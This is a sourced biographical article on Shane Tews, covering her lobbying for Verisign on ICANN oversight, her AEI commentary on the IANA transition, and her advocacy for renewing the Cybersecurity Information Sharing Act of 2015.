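# Shane Tews: career in technology policy from Verisign to the American Enterprise Institute

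## Early career and government relations at Verisign, 1989–2012

Shane Tews is an American technology-policy specialist in Washington, DC. She is president of Logan Circle Strategies, an advisory firm, and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that publishes her work. According to Constituting America's *Shane Tews*, she also chairs the board of TechFreedom, a technology-policy group, and the Washington chapter of the Internet Society.

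Tews spent about eleven years in government relations at Verisign, the company that keeps the master list of internet names ending in .com. Government relations means representing an organisation's interests to legislators, ministries and regulators, including through lobbying. The dates and titles of her career come mostly from biographies that Tews or her hosts supplied, but letters, lobbying filings and election records provide firmer evidence for the Verisign years.

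### Posts before Verisign

Tews began her career in 1989 as a staff assistant at the Department of Transportation, where she handled the Secretary's schedule and advance work for official trips. In 1991 she became special assistant to the assistant secretary who dealt with Congress and the states. That year she moved to the George H. W. Bush White House, where until 1992 she was deputy associate director of the Office of Cabinet Affairs, which linked the president's staff with the departments. From 1992 to 1995 she was legislative director for Representative Gary Franks, a Connecticut Republican.

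She then left government for Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market advocacy group, and directed its government relations from 1995 to 1997. From 1997 to 2001, she held her last post before Verisign at the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, the liquor producers' trade association. These dates are from Constituting America.

The other biographies agree on her employers but differ on some titles. ICANNWiki's *Shane Tews*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet governance, places her in the Bush administration's Office of Legislative Affairs, while the other two place her in Cabinet Affairs. At the spirits council, she was vice president for federal affairs according to Constituting America, vice president for government relations according to the IGF 2019 conference biography *Shane Tews*, and a "senior representative" lobbying on taxes and advertising according to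 ICANNWiki. Cyber Florida's *Episode 74 — Shane Tews*, the summary of a 2026 podcast interview, adds that she helped introduce modems to the Bush White House, and the podcast is the only source for this detail.

On another podcast, Forcepoint's *Navigating AI Policy*, Tews said that Verisign hired her in 2001 because a previous job had taught her the commerce clause of the US Constitution. The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts also read it as a limit on how far a state may obstruct that trade. She did not name the job, but it was probably the one at the spirits council. The constitutional amendment that ended Prohibition left each state to write its own alcohol rules, so a distiller selling nationwide constantly faces commerce clause questions. She described her task at Verisign as explaining to legislators and regulators how the internet would work across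 state borders, and later across national ones. She now sees the same state-border problem returning with artificial intelligence.

### How a .com name works, and who controls it

A domain name stands in for a number. Kruger (2009), in *Internet Domain Names*, a background report for Congress, gave the example of thomas.loc.gov, then the address of the Library of Congress's legislative site, which stood for 140.147.248.9. The domain name system (DNS) is what translates the one into the other. Getting a name into that system takes four steps:

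1. A customer who wants example.com goes to a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy.
2. The registrar checks the .com master database to see whether anybody already holds the name.
3. If nobody does, the registrar sends an order to Verisign, the registry for .com. Verisign enters the name in the database, together with the name servers (the computers that will hold the details for that name).
4. The registrar pays Verisign a wholesale fee for each year of registration and charges the customer a retail price of its own choosing.

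When someone types example.com, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a computer that an internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for .com. One of these servers, which Verisign runs, then directs it to the name servers for example.com, and those supply the IP address of the machine that holds the site. The lookup normally takes a fraction of a second. It depends on the root zone file, the list of endings that every root server carries. If an ending is missing from that file, people can't, for practical purposes, reach sites that use it.

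Verisign runs the .com database and its servers under a contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes Verisign as a wholesaler of .com names. During Tews's years at Verisign, NTIA oversaw both organizations and could approve or refuse any change to the root zone file, a power the United States gave up in 2016 with the IANA transition. No statute gave Commerce authority over the domain name system. Its influence came from agreements, four of which mattered to Verisign by mid-2009.

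| Agreement | Parties | What it covered | Position in mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Project Agreement | Commerce and ICANN | ICANN's commitments on transparency, accountability and private-sector management | Due to expire on 30 September 2009 |
| IANA contract | Commerce and ICANN | Allocating blocks of numerical addresses, editing the root zone file, assigning protocol numbers | Running to September 2011 |
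| Cooperative agreement | Commerce and Verisign | Maintaining the official root zone file; Commerce's say over .com prices and renewal | In force, with an amendment from 2006 |
| .com registry agreement | ICANN and Verisign | Operating .com, including the maximum fee | Due for renewal in 2012 |

The 2006 amendment best explains why Verisign needed a Washington office. ICANN and Verisign had settled a lawsuit by negotiating a new .com agreement, which Commerce had to approve. According to the Department of Commerce (2006), officials spent nine months on the review, took advice from the Justice Department's antitrust division, met supporters and opponents, and received letters from members of Congress on both sides. They approved the deal on 29 November 2006 with conditions. Verisign would need Commerce's written approval to change the pricing terms or renew the agreement. If Commerce refused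 a renewal, it could open the running of .com to competitors.

*Web giants debate dot-com agreement on Hill*, a 2006 news report, explained that the agreement let Verisign raise its fee by up to 7 percent in four of the next six years. Four such increases would bring the starting fee of $6 to $7.86 (6 × 1.07⁴), and by 2012 Verisign was charging $7.85. Verisign's .com revenue depended on the consent of one government department, and with about 105 million .com names registered that year, each extra dollar on the fee was worth about $105 million annually while hardly changing the cost of providing the service.

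### The letter of 14 May 2009

The best record of Tews's work in these years is a short letter to Fiona Alexander, who headed NTIA's international office (Tews, 2009). Tews signed it as Verisign's vice president for global public policy and government relations. The letter reported a meeting two days earlier between six NTIA officials, including Alexander, and four people from Verisign. Tews attended with Raynor Dahlquist and Pat Kane from the naming business and Ken Silva, the chief technology officer.

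Tews wrote the letter to comply with a disclosure rule. Under the rule, described in NTIA's *Assessment of the Transition of the Technical Coordination and Management* (2009), anyone who discussed the inquiry with the agency in person had two business days to file a summary for the public record. Tews filed hers on the second day. The rule did not cover NTIA's conversations with members of Congress, their staff or foreign officials, so the docket shows only part of the lobbying. Because Tews was reporting that a conversation had taken place, her letter includes only one sentence on what was discussed.

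Their subject was the Joint Project Agreement, which Tews called the "Joint Partnership Agreement". It began in 1998, when the Commerce Department and ICANN signed a memorandum on moving management of the domain name system from the government to the private sector. They renewed it several times, and the 2006 version, the first to be called the Joint Project Agreement, ran for three years. ICANN agreed to be more transparent and accountable, to promote competition and to take proper account of governments' advice. On 24 April 2009, with five months left, NTIA asked the public whether ICANN had made enough progress to let the agreement lapse.

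Verisign wanted another year before Commerce stopped reviewing ICANN. Tews said the extra time would help to put an appeals mechanism in place first, and that ICANN's decision-making needed oversight to keep it accountable and transparent. She did not say who would hear appeals, who could bring them, or whether the results would bind ICANN. She also did not mention Verisign's own stake. The company held its main business under a contract with ICANN and had been in litigation with ICANN only three years before, so it would have benefited from a way to challenge ICANN's decisions without a lawsuit.

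Others proposed more definite designs. ICANN already had an ombudsman, a committee to reconsider decisions and an independent review process. Kruger recounts that on 4 May Viviane Reding, the European commissioner responsible for the internet, proposed that a small international tribunal review ICANN's decisions. ICANN's board then put forward two ideas for consultation in ICANN (2009), a letter to NTIA dated 8 June. One was a standing tribunal of jurists and technical experts to test whether board decisions were fair, soundly reasoned and within the board's powers. The other would allow large majorities across ICANN's councils and advisory committees to force the board to re-examine a decision.

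The board opposed any extension. It argued mainly that the Joint Project Agreement had never been an oversight mechanism, because Commerce's real leverage lay in the IANA contract, which would continue regardless. NTIA conceded much of this in its notice, writing that the arrangement gave the department no oversight "in the traditional context of regulation". The board also warned that an eighth temporary agreement would encourage other governments to demand a role. The legal point seems right, because Commerce could not have used the agreement to overturn an ICANN decision. But ICANN had been obliged to defend its record in public each time the agreement was due to expire, and Verisign would lose that scrutiny if the agreement simply ended.

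Like Verisign, many American industry groups thought ICANN was not yet accountable enough, while many foreign governments and organisations thought it wrong for one country to keep so much control over a worldwide system. At a House hearing on 4 June, most of the committee members who spoke favoured extending the agreement or signing something similar. The Internet Commerce Association's *Congressional ICANN Oversight Hearing Has A Bipartisan Theme* noted press reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Rick Boucher, would recommend a one-year extension. Verisign had asked for the same length a month before, though this may be a coincidence, since a year was the natural unit.

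Tews filed Verisign's formal comment on 8 June, according to NTIA's list of submissions, *Public Comments on DNS Transition* (2009). Later that month, she, Dahlquist and Silva met Alexander and her colleague Larry Atlas again at ICANN's meeting in Sydney (NTIA, 2009).

Commerce did not extend the Joint Project Agreement by the extra year Verisign had sought. On 30 September 2009, the day the agreement expired, Commerce and ICANN signed the Affirmation of Commitments, which had no expiry date. It kept the regular scrutiny of ICANN that Verisign wanted, but replaced Commerce's periodic reviews with reviews by teams drawn from ICANN's community and from governments. It also committed ICANN to remaining a nonprofit headquartered in the United States. Verisign had also wanted a way to appeal board decisions, but the Affirmation included this only as something to consider.

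### Lobbying filings, hearings and industry boards

There is less evidence of what else Tews handled. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship*, which covers Verisign's in-house lobbying, lists a "Shannon Tews" as vice president, global public policy, and LegiList's *Internet web domain names and internet security* lists a "Shannon J Tews" with the same title. This is almost certainly her, because the surname, employer and title all match. However, the ProPublica record provides little information about the subjects she worked on, because the bills it lists date from 2013 to 2015, after she had left.

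The lobbying filings of an outside firm, Morhard & Associates, give more detail about the company's agenda. According to ProPublica, the firm began working for Verisign on 14 November 2006, two weeks before Commerce approved the .com agreement, and its fees totalled about $1.1 million by 2012. Its quarterly reports regularly listed lobbying on the .com agreement, internet governance, cybersecurity and data protection. Until the autumn of 2009, the firm described the .com item as domain name registration. In its report for the last quarter of that year, signed on 20 January 2010, it changed the wording to "registration and pricing" (Morhard 2010, *Lobbying Report*). The filings name Morhard's own lobbyists, not Tews. But IGF 2019 describes her as responsible for the planning and daily management of Verisign's government relations worldwide, and if that is right, she oversaw work on these subjects.

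Some of the lobbying had little to do with .com. Morhard's firm also lobbied on electronic medical records, which fits with the identity-checking and encryption services Verisign sold until 2010, when Symantec bought that business. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* entry for another firm shows that it worked for Verisign on the online piracy bills of 2010 and 2011, including the Stop Online Piracy Act. Tews is again not among the lobbyists listed.

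Verisign also dealt with NTIA on domain name security. A weakness in the DNS let criminals plant false answers that sent people to fraudulent copies of websites, such as a bank's. The remedy was to digitally sign DNS data, beginning with the root zone. NTIA asked for comments on doing this in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008), and in June 2009 the government announced that it would work with ICANN and Verisign on an interim system. Ashley Heineman, the NTIA contact for the 2008 notice, was also at the May meeting with Tews. There is no record of whether Tews had any part in the signing project.

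Tews was treasurer of Verisign's political action committee, a fund through which the company's employees could give to candidates, in the 2010 election cycle. ProPublica's *Verisign Inc. PAC* shows that the committee took in $56,473 over the cycle, spent $29,214, and had $109,933 at the end of 2010. Verisign spent far more on lobbying. Influence Explorer's *VeriSign Inc* lists $890,000 in lobbying spending for the 2012 cycle and six outside firms.

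Other people spoke for Verisign at congressional hearings. Rick White, a former congressman on a Verisign advisory committee, defended the .com agreement before the House Small Business Committee in June 2006. Silva was the company's witness at a Senate hearing on ICANN that September, as recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 109-1152* (2011). Government relations staff normally arrange meetings and do the preparatory work, while an engineer or a well-known figure speaks publicly. Tews did appear on panels, including workshops at the 2010 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN-convened meeting that debates internet policy but makes no binding decisions. Tews also appeared at a TechFreedom event in January 2011 on who would govern the internet in 2020.

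She also sat on several industry boards. IGF 2019 lists the European American Business Council, the Information Technology Industry Council and the United States Telecommunications Training Institute, and says she chaired the public policy committee of TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies. ICANNWiki adds the Internet Alliance. She joined the board of the Internet Education Foundation in 2004 and became vice chair in 2011; this is the only seat with firm dates. Constituting America also lists the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which the other biographies call the Information Technology Industry Foundation.

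Such seats are useful to a lobbyist because a trade association can argue a member's case without naming the member. The European American Business Council, the Internet Alliance and TechNet all filed comments in the 2009 inquiry on the same day as Verisign, but so did dozens of other organisations, so the shared date is not evidence that Tews was involved. The training institute, which teaches communications officials from developing countries, is more closely connected to Verisign's lobbying, because Morhard's firm was lobbying Congress on the company's behalf in support of overseas training programmes of that kind.

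Sources differ on her title at Verisign. Constituting America lists her as vice president of global public policy and government relations for the whole period from 2001 to 2012, while ICANNWiki lists "Senior Washington Representative" as a title she once held. A promotion would explain the difference, and the 2009 letter shows that she was vice president by then.

Tews said on the Forcepoint podcast that she had been to over 50 ICANN meetings, a figure she often links to this period. If she meant ICANN's main public meetings, they cannot all date from her eleven years at Verisign. ICANN was holding three a year in 2009, which would come to 33 over eleven years.

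Tews left Verisign in 2012, the year its .com agreement came up for renewal. The Commerce Department approved a new agreement at the end of November. Verisign announced that its fee would stay at $7.85 per name for six years, without the four increases of up to 7 percent allowed under the old formula. Those increases could have raised the fee to $10.29, which would have brought in about $256 million more a year on 105 million names. The terms surprised investors, and Verisign's shares fell 14 percent by midday. Tews's biographies give only the year of her departure, so it is unclear whether she was still at the company when the department made its decision.

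## Logan Circle Strategies, AEI and the debate over ICANN, 2012–2022

After Verisign, Tews went into consulting, and within about two years she was also publishing on internet policy at a think tank. She has done both ever since.

### Consulting work

Tews next worked for 463 Communications, a firm with offices in Washington and San Francisco that ran policy and publicity campaigns. Constituting America lists her as principal and chief policy officer there from 2012 to 2015, but 463 Communications (2013) announced her appointment as a principal on 18 July 2013. She may have worked for the firm before the announcement, or 2012 may be the year she left Verisign. Because the press release was written at the time, mid-2013 is the safer date for her appointment as principal. In the release, the firm's co-founder Tom Galvin said that the expertise of Tews and another new recruit lay in "shaping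 debates" and helping clients "cut through the noise".

The firm later changed its name to Vrge, and Tews stayed on as an outside policy consultant from 2015 to 2019. She has also been president of her own firm, Logan Circle Strategies, since 2014, so for about a year she held senior posts at two consultancies.

The fullest description of Logan Circle Strategies' work is one sentence in IGF 2019, which says Tews helps clients coordinate their approach to communications technology and cybersecurity policy around the world. Other biographies call it a strategic advisory firm and give only her title, though Constituting America adds the start date. None of the biographies names a client or explains how the firm was founded, so its size and whose interests it represents are unclear.

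### The AEI fellowship

Tews joined AEI as a visiting fellow at its Center for Internet, Communications, and Technology Policy, which opened in 2013 under the economist Jeffrey Eisenach. Lee asked Eisenach about the center's purpose just before the launch, in the interview *Why Verizon and AT&T are more innovative than 'the left' thinks*. Eisenach said he wanted to push back against growing government control of the internet, and that he preferred antitrust cases, brought after a company had done harm, to rules set in advance. Tews had similar views. In an early commentary, she objected to making software developers follow regulations written decades ago for telephone companies.

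No biography gives the date she joined AEI. Constituting America gives years for every job back to 1989 but omits AEI. The 463 release of July 2013 does not mention AEI either, which suggests that she joined later. In 2014 she and one of the center's research assistants wrote about a conference it had held, so she was probably attached to the center by then. The earliest firm evidence for her title is from May 2016, when the Federalist Society introduced her as a visiting fellow in *Should the United States Cede Control of the Internet?*

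IGF 2019 still calls her a visiting fellow and adds that she managed the center's program on internet governance and cybersecurity. Her 2022 IGF-USA biography lists her as a nonresident senior fellow. The description of her AEI podcast, *Explain to Shane*, which began in about 2020, even now calls her a visiting fellow. If AEI wrote that description at the launch and never updated it, her title changed between about 2020 and 2022.

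### Disclosure of outside work

A scholar with either AEI title can publish under AEI's name while earning money elsewhere. Readers therefore need to know about the other work, especially when that work is influencing policy debates for clients.

Much of the evidence on what readers could learn about Tews's affiliations comes from the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that circulates summaries of communications-policy news. Its page on Tews lists ten of her commentaries. Eight end with a note identifying her as chief policy officer of 463 Communications, and a note on one from December 2016 says she consulted for Vrge. The tenth, which praises the Federal Communications Commission for becoming more transparent, has no note.

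The notes therefore disclosed her job at 463, but they were incomplete. None of them mentions Logan Circle Strategies, even in December 2016, two years after she became its president, and none names any clients. One of the 2014 commentaries welcomed plans by Google and Yahoo to encrypt their email services. A reader could learn from the note that Tews worked for a communications firm, but not whether either company was paying it. There is no evidence that either was, or that any client influenced what she wrote. Benton, rather than AEI, may have written the notes, and they don't show what AEI required its fellows to disclose.

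Her introductions at events also varied. In May 2016, the Federalist Society gave only her AEI title. Elon University's *Plenary Panel* (2016), an account of a debate she moderated that July, mentions Vrge, AEI and Logan Circle Strategies.

### "Explain to Shane" and board posts

On her AEI podcast, "Explain to Shane", Tews interviews people from the technology industry about how their products and systems work. The show's premise is that policy debates go badly when the participants don't understand the technology. Rephonic's podcast directory entry, *Explain to Shane*, listed 145 episodes by mid-2026 and estimated a rate of two a month over six years. Topics have ranged from phishing and satellites to drug shortages. AEI also publishes interviews under her name, including *Why Is It So Hard to Stay Safe Online?* (Tews, 2026), in which she and Greg Oslan discussed scams that catch even experienced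 users. In June 2026 the legal site Lawfare carried a joint episode, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Tews, 2026), which covered subjects including an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

She is vice chair of the Internet Education Foundation. According to an undated biography on ICANN's website, the foundation handles outside work for the Congressional Internet Caucus and runs the annual State of the Net conference. She also chairs TechFreedom's board and sits on the board of SeedAI, an AI nonprofit. IGF-USA and Constituting America list her as chair of the Internet Society's Washington chapter, while the ICANN biography lists her as vice chair. She may have held one post after the other.

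Tews also chairs the Internet Governance Forum's Dynamic Coalition on the Internet of Things, a working group on connected devices, and used to co-chair IGF-USA, the forum's American counterpart.

### The proposal to end US oversight

In her first years at AEI, Tews focused mainly on ICANN, a subject she knew from Verisign. In 2009 she had asked NTIA, on Verisign's behalf, to keep reviewing ICANN until there was a way to appeal its decisions. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it wanted to give up its remaining oversight role.

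That role came from the IANA contract. When the operator of an ending such as .com needed to change its entry in the root zone file, ICANN processed the request, NTIA authorized it, and Verisign edited the file. NTIA proposed to remove the authorization step. It called its part "procedural" and pointed out that the government had promised in 1998 to hand the system to the private sector.

NTIA asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan by companies, engineers, civil society and governments, the groups that make up the multistakeholder model. The plan had to have broad support and satisfy four conditions:

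- It had to support and strengthen the multistakeholder model.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure, stable and resilient.
- It had to meet the needs of the customers who relied on IANA services.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental body. The existing contract ran until 30 September 2015, and nothing would change before then.

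### Tews's argument for safeguards first

Tews accepted that the government had always intended the handover, and she objected only to the order of events. She made her case most fully in *ICANN's accountability and transparency mechanisms need to be in place*, a commentary she wrote while at 463. As long as the United States held the contract, she argued, it was a "backstop" if ICANN went wrong. She wanted the global community to build a replacement that could hold ICANN to account before the government gave up the contract. She left the design of that replacement to others, as she had in 2009.

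Soon after the announcement in 2014, she warned in other commentaries that there was no public plan for who would manage the root zone, and that politicians might censor the internet by keeping domain endings out of it. Her example was Jay Rockefeller, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had written to the Obama administration to suggest that it keep .sucks out of the root zone, then praised NTIA's decision a day later. She wrote that foreign governments had sent similar letters for years, but that nobody had taken the threat seriously while the United States was in charge.

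The example is awkward for her argument, because Rockefeller was an American senator pressing the American government. The handover would end whatever protection the Commerce Department gave by not acting on such requests, but it would also leave senators like Rockefeller with no department to press.

That April she criticised NETmundial, an internet governance conference in Brazil, after WikiLeaks published a draft of its conclusions before the delegates arrived. She did not object to principles such as free expression and privacy, but she expected that governments would end up putting them into practice.

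Her most concrete example came from ICANN's London meeting that summer. ICANN was adding hundreds of new domain endings, including .wine and .vin. France wanted to protect the place names on its wine labels, since an outsider might register the name of a famous region under the new endings. The dispute had dragged on through several meetings of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN. Tews thought France should pursue the matter in trade negotiations. She asked how anyone could trust governments to leave the IANA functions alone if they would bring a trade quarrel into a technical body.

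The worry was reasonable, although the dispute was about which new domain endings ICANN should approve and on what terms. The IANA functions applied only after approval, when staff entered the ending in the root. The dispute had also started while the US contract was still in force, so American oversight had not kept trade politics out of ICANN.

Others shared her concern about timing. In CircleID's *The Path Forward* (2014), one commentator described feeling like "one of the lonely people in the ICANN community" for questioning the decision. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that nobody could assume the system would work as well without outside accountability. ICANN's chair, Steve Crocker, replied in the institute's *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI's ICANN Accountability Concerns* that it was just as valid to assume it would. He also asked what the Commerce Department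 had done in the IANA process, and therefore what would change once it stepped away.

### The 2016 debates

The drafting took longer than NTIA had planned, and the contract continued for an extra year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, ICANN's board sent the finished plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016, and NTIA approved it on 9 June.

Five days later AEI published a paper on cyberspace strategy that opposed the handover. It called for an independent body, shielded from ICANN's politics, to supervise the IANA functions, according to the Washington Examiner's *AEI* (2016), which did not name the authors. Eisenach later mentioned writing an AEI report on the subject that year "with other AEI scholars", whom he did not name, in a commentary summarised in the Benton Institute's *Taking cyber power seriously*. Tews may have been one of them, but neither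 source supports attributing the paper to her. Its proposal also reflected distrust of the multistakeholder community as a supervisor, whereas Tews had argued under her own name that this community should hold ICANN to account.

In 2016 Tews took part mostly as a commentator and moderator. In May, ahead of a Senate hearing, she discussed the handover plan on the Federalist Society's podcast with John Kneuer, a consultant who supported it. She also joined a TechFreedom podcast about internet governance issues beyond the dispute between President Obama and Senator Ted Cruz, the plan's leading opponent in Congress.

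On 14 July she moderated a panel of six at IGF-USA. According to a digest at Brown University, the argument had changed considerably since 2014. The panelists debated whether the new safeguards were good enough to rely on yet, and none of them defended permanent American control.

Under the plan, ICANN's communities could together remove individual directors, dismiss the whole board and reject budgets. Changes to the most important bylaws would need their approval. Berin Szoka, TechFreedom's president, wanted them to have the stronger rights of members under California law, including a vote to approve every budget. He said the communities had asked for this and the board had refused. Jonathan Zuck of ACT, an app developers' association, had helped design the safeguards and also preferred membership. But he said some groups were nervous about having to incorporate to become members, and that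 the compromise kept the powers that mattered most.

The plan also postponed some questions, including which country's laws should apply to ICANN in the long run. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics wanted a delay of a year or two, with NTIA able to take the functions back if the arrangement failed. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, joked that the American founders had also left the Bill of Rights for later. Stout answered that the founders had the states to fall back on if the federal government failed, and that ICANN needed "a similar kind of backstop". Tews had also called the US role a "backstop" in her commentary.

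DelBianco made the fullest case for going ahead. He argued that the plan contained "accountability measures over ICANN that NTIA never dreamed of", and that the communities would need them most in the crises the sceptics were predicting. If the United States delayed, it would also lose the trust of undecided governments and strengthen the argument that the United Nations should take over. He added that NTIA's power was weaker than it looked, because internet providers around the world used ICANN's root by choice and no American official could order them to keep doing so.

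Stout had a good answer to this last point, which was that nobody would be fighting over American involvement if it counted for so little. DelBianco was probably right about the legal power and Stout about the political effect, since American backing was part of the reason providers could trust the root.

As moderator, Tews did not take a side, but she pressed the plan's defenders. She said ICANN existed to coordinate technical identifiers, yet the document discussed proxy fights and human rights, and she asked whether they had done enough to reassure people about "mission creep." Zuck said no. He argued that no document could stop ICANN from doing something the whole community wanted, and that anyone afraid of that was afraid of the multistakeholder model itself. Tews also asked whether use of the root should stay voluntary. DelBianco said it should, because nobody would go along with a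 forced system.

Szoka also noted that Tews's former employer, Verisign, worth about $9 billion, depended on renewing its .com contract, and that the government was about to agree to the renewal. Tews had left the company four years earlier, and the digest includes no response from her.

### The handover and its aftermath

NTIA told ICANN on 16 August 2016 that it would let the contract expire on 1 October unless there was a significant impediment. According to CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016), TechFreedom called this illegal the next day because Congress had barred the use of taxpayers' money for the handover. Tews now chairs TechFreedom's board, but there is no sign that she did so then.

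Opponents in Congress did not get the ban they wanted in the next spending bill. Four states sued on 28 September. Two days later, Judge George Hanks Jr. rejected in a single sentence their request to block the handover, according to Next TV's *Judge Rejects AG Attempt to Block IANA Transition* (2016). NetChoice, Mozilla and others had filed a brief supporting the government.

The contract expired on schedule. A new organisation, Public Technical Identifiers, took over the IANA functions with the same staff, according to Light Reading's *GOP Fails to Block Transfer of Net-Naming Operation* (2016). NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) recorded that on 20 October the agency stopped requiring Verisign to get its approval for changes to the root zone. Verisign continued to maintain the root zone file, now under a contract with ICANN. The two had tested the new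 procedure for 90 days beforehand, and NTIA described it as the only technical change in how the system operated.

Tews got part of what she had asked for. ICANN's new bylaws took effect as its contract with the US government expired, so the safeguards were formally in place, but the communities had never used them. Stout and Szoka had wanted a trial period during which the United States could still step in, but this did not happen.

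The dispute continued in early 2018, when it emerged that David Redl, the Trump administration's choice to head NTIA, had apparently promised Cruz a panel of experts to study ways of "unwinding" the handover, according to Brookings' *U.S. government should not reverse course on internet governance transition*. The handover stood, and in 2022 a group that included Keith Drazek of Verisign and the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller looked back on it. CircleID's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), a summary by one member of the group, credited careful planning for the successful transfer. In the full version, of the same title, Drazek, Carter and colleagues (2022) were still assessing how far ICANN had carried out the promised reforms.

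## Cybersecurity, encryption and privacy at AEI

Tews was already writing about hacking and personal data in 2014, during the dispute over ICANN. The best sources for her current views are her AEI articles and a two-part interview she gave to the security company Forcepoint in autumn 2025. Many of her other recent pieces are edited interviews from her podcast, "Explain to Shane", where most of the opinions are her guests'.

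### Threat sharing and the 2015 Act

A bank that spots an attack on its network can help other banks block it by telling them which addresses the hackers are using and what their malicious files look like. But the bank's lawyers may advise it to keep quiet, because customers could sue over the release of their data and regulators could use the report against the bank.

After an AEI conference on cybersecurity in 2014, Tews and a research assistant called for companies and government to share information more freely, according to a summary on the Benton Institute's page. They backed the House's Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act and agreed with Keith Alexander, the retired head of the National Security Agency, that companies should be protected from liability when they shared information. They thought it would be hard to decide how far this protection should go. In another commentary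 that year, Tews supported a bill to set up a national center for exchanging threat data, which she compared to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but she was less sure that companies would use it.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. It lets companies monitor their own networks, or hire others to do so, and voluntarily share what they find with one another and with the government. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) lists the conditions for legal protection. The information must be a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", the company must have checked it for personal information and removed any, and the purpose must be to protect a system or its data from a threat or weakness. A company that meets these conditions is protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing, and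 outsiders can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes the Department of Homeland Security's system for automatically sharing information about cyber threats. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its own security equipment. When someone submits an indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, the department's server passes it to the other participants. Most indicators come from government agencies, although companies can submit them too.

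Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since renewed it only for months at a time. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) covers the first extension, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) covers the second, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the third.

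| Dates | Status of the Act | What Tews published |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | – |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | – |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Articles on 17 November and 18 December calling for its return |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | – |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force, at first until 30 September | Post on 2 November calling for renewal |

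Tews made her fullest case for the Act in *Restoring America's Cyber Shield* (2025). She argued that without the Act, a bank that reported odd activity on its network could face privacy suits, and JPMorgan Chase might break laws against price-fixing by warning Bank of America about an attack. Freedom-of-information requests could expose a company's defences. If a firm reported a breach to help others, the Securities and Exchange Commission might use the report against it. She wrote that threat sharing had already fallen by an estimated 80 percent.

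The article came out five days after Congress restored the Act, so its main demand was out of date. She also did not say who made the 80 percent estimate. The Congressional Research Service gives no such figure, but it also warns that without the Act companies "may be less willing" to share, and that both the exchange of threat information between companies and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". The department may still be able to run its automated system, because it started work on it under earlier powers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Still, a bank's lawyers would rather rely on a statute than on a policy statement, and voluntary sharing works badly when lawyers are worried about the legal risk.

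Better evidence for the Act comes from the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. According to Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the Act helped companies and the FBI contain the hackers in the United States and share information with 80 other countries. The main objection in 2015 was that companies would hand people's personal data to the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared such data in violation of the Act.

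A dispute over speech is now holding up the Act's renewal. Tews blames politicians who confuse the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose work on online content angered many Republicans. She is right that the Act covers technical data, not social media posts. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He may understand the difference and want something in return for his support. Tews has also called it dangerous to use the law as leverage over an agency's unrelated actions.

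Tews called the Act "no longer active" in her introduction to a December 2025 podcast write-up, *Will Congress Allow One of the Nation's Critical Cybersecurity Laws to Lapse?*, though it was in force until the end of January. Her guest Cristin Flynn Goodwin, a cybersecurity lawyer, advised companies to check any contracts that borrow the Act's definitions and to document every decision to share information. Another guest, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wanted the law to stay technology-neutral but saw no harm in mentioning AI.

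According to Cyber Florida, Tews discussed the subject again on a 2026 podcast, talking about companies that don't know they have lost their liability protection. Companies still had that protection for nearly all of 2026. Her broader concern is easier to defend, because Davis Wright Tremaine also warned that short renewals and occasional lapses leave companies unsure whether they can rely on the Act.

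Her latest appeal followed a scare over PHP, a programming language that many websites use to build pages on their servers. On 21 October 2026 the NSA (2026) urged users to install critical patches. The next day DiMolfetta (2026), in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*, reported that the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. In *The PHP Cyber Incident Shows that Congress Needs to Patch Its Own Code* (Tews, 2026), published on 2 November, she urged Congress to make renewing the Act its top priority for the session after the midterm elections. The incident illustrates well why fast warnings matter, but it can't show what happens without the Act, which was in force throughout.

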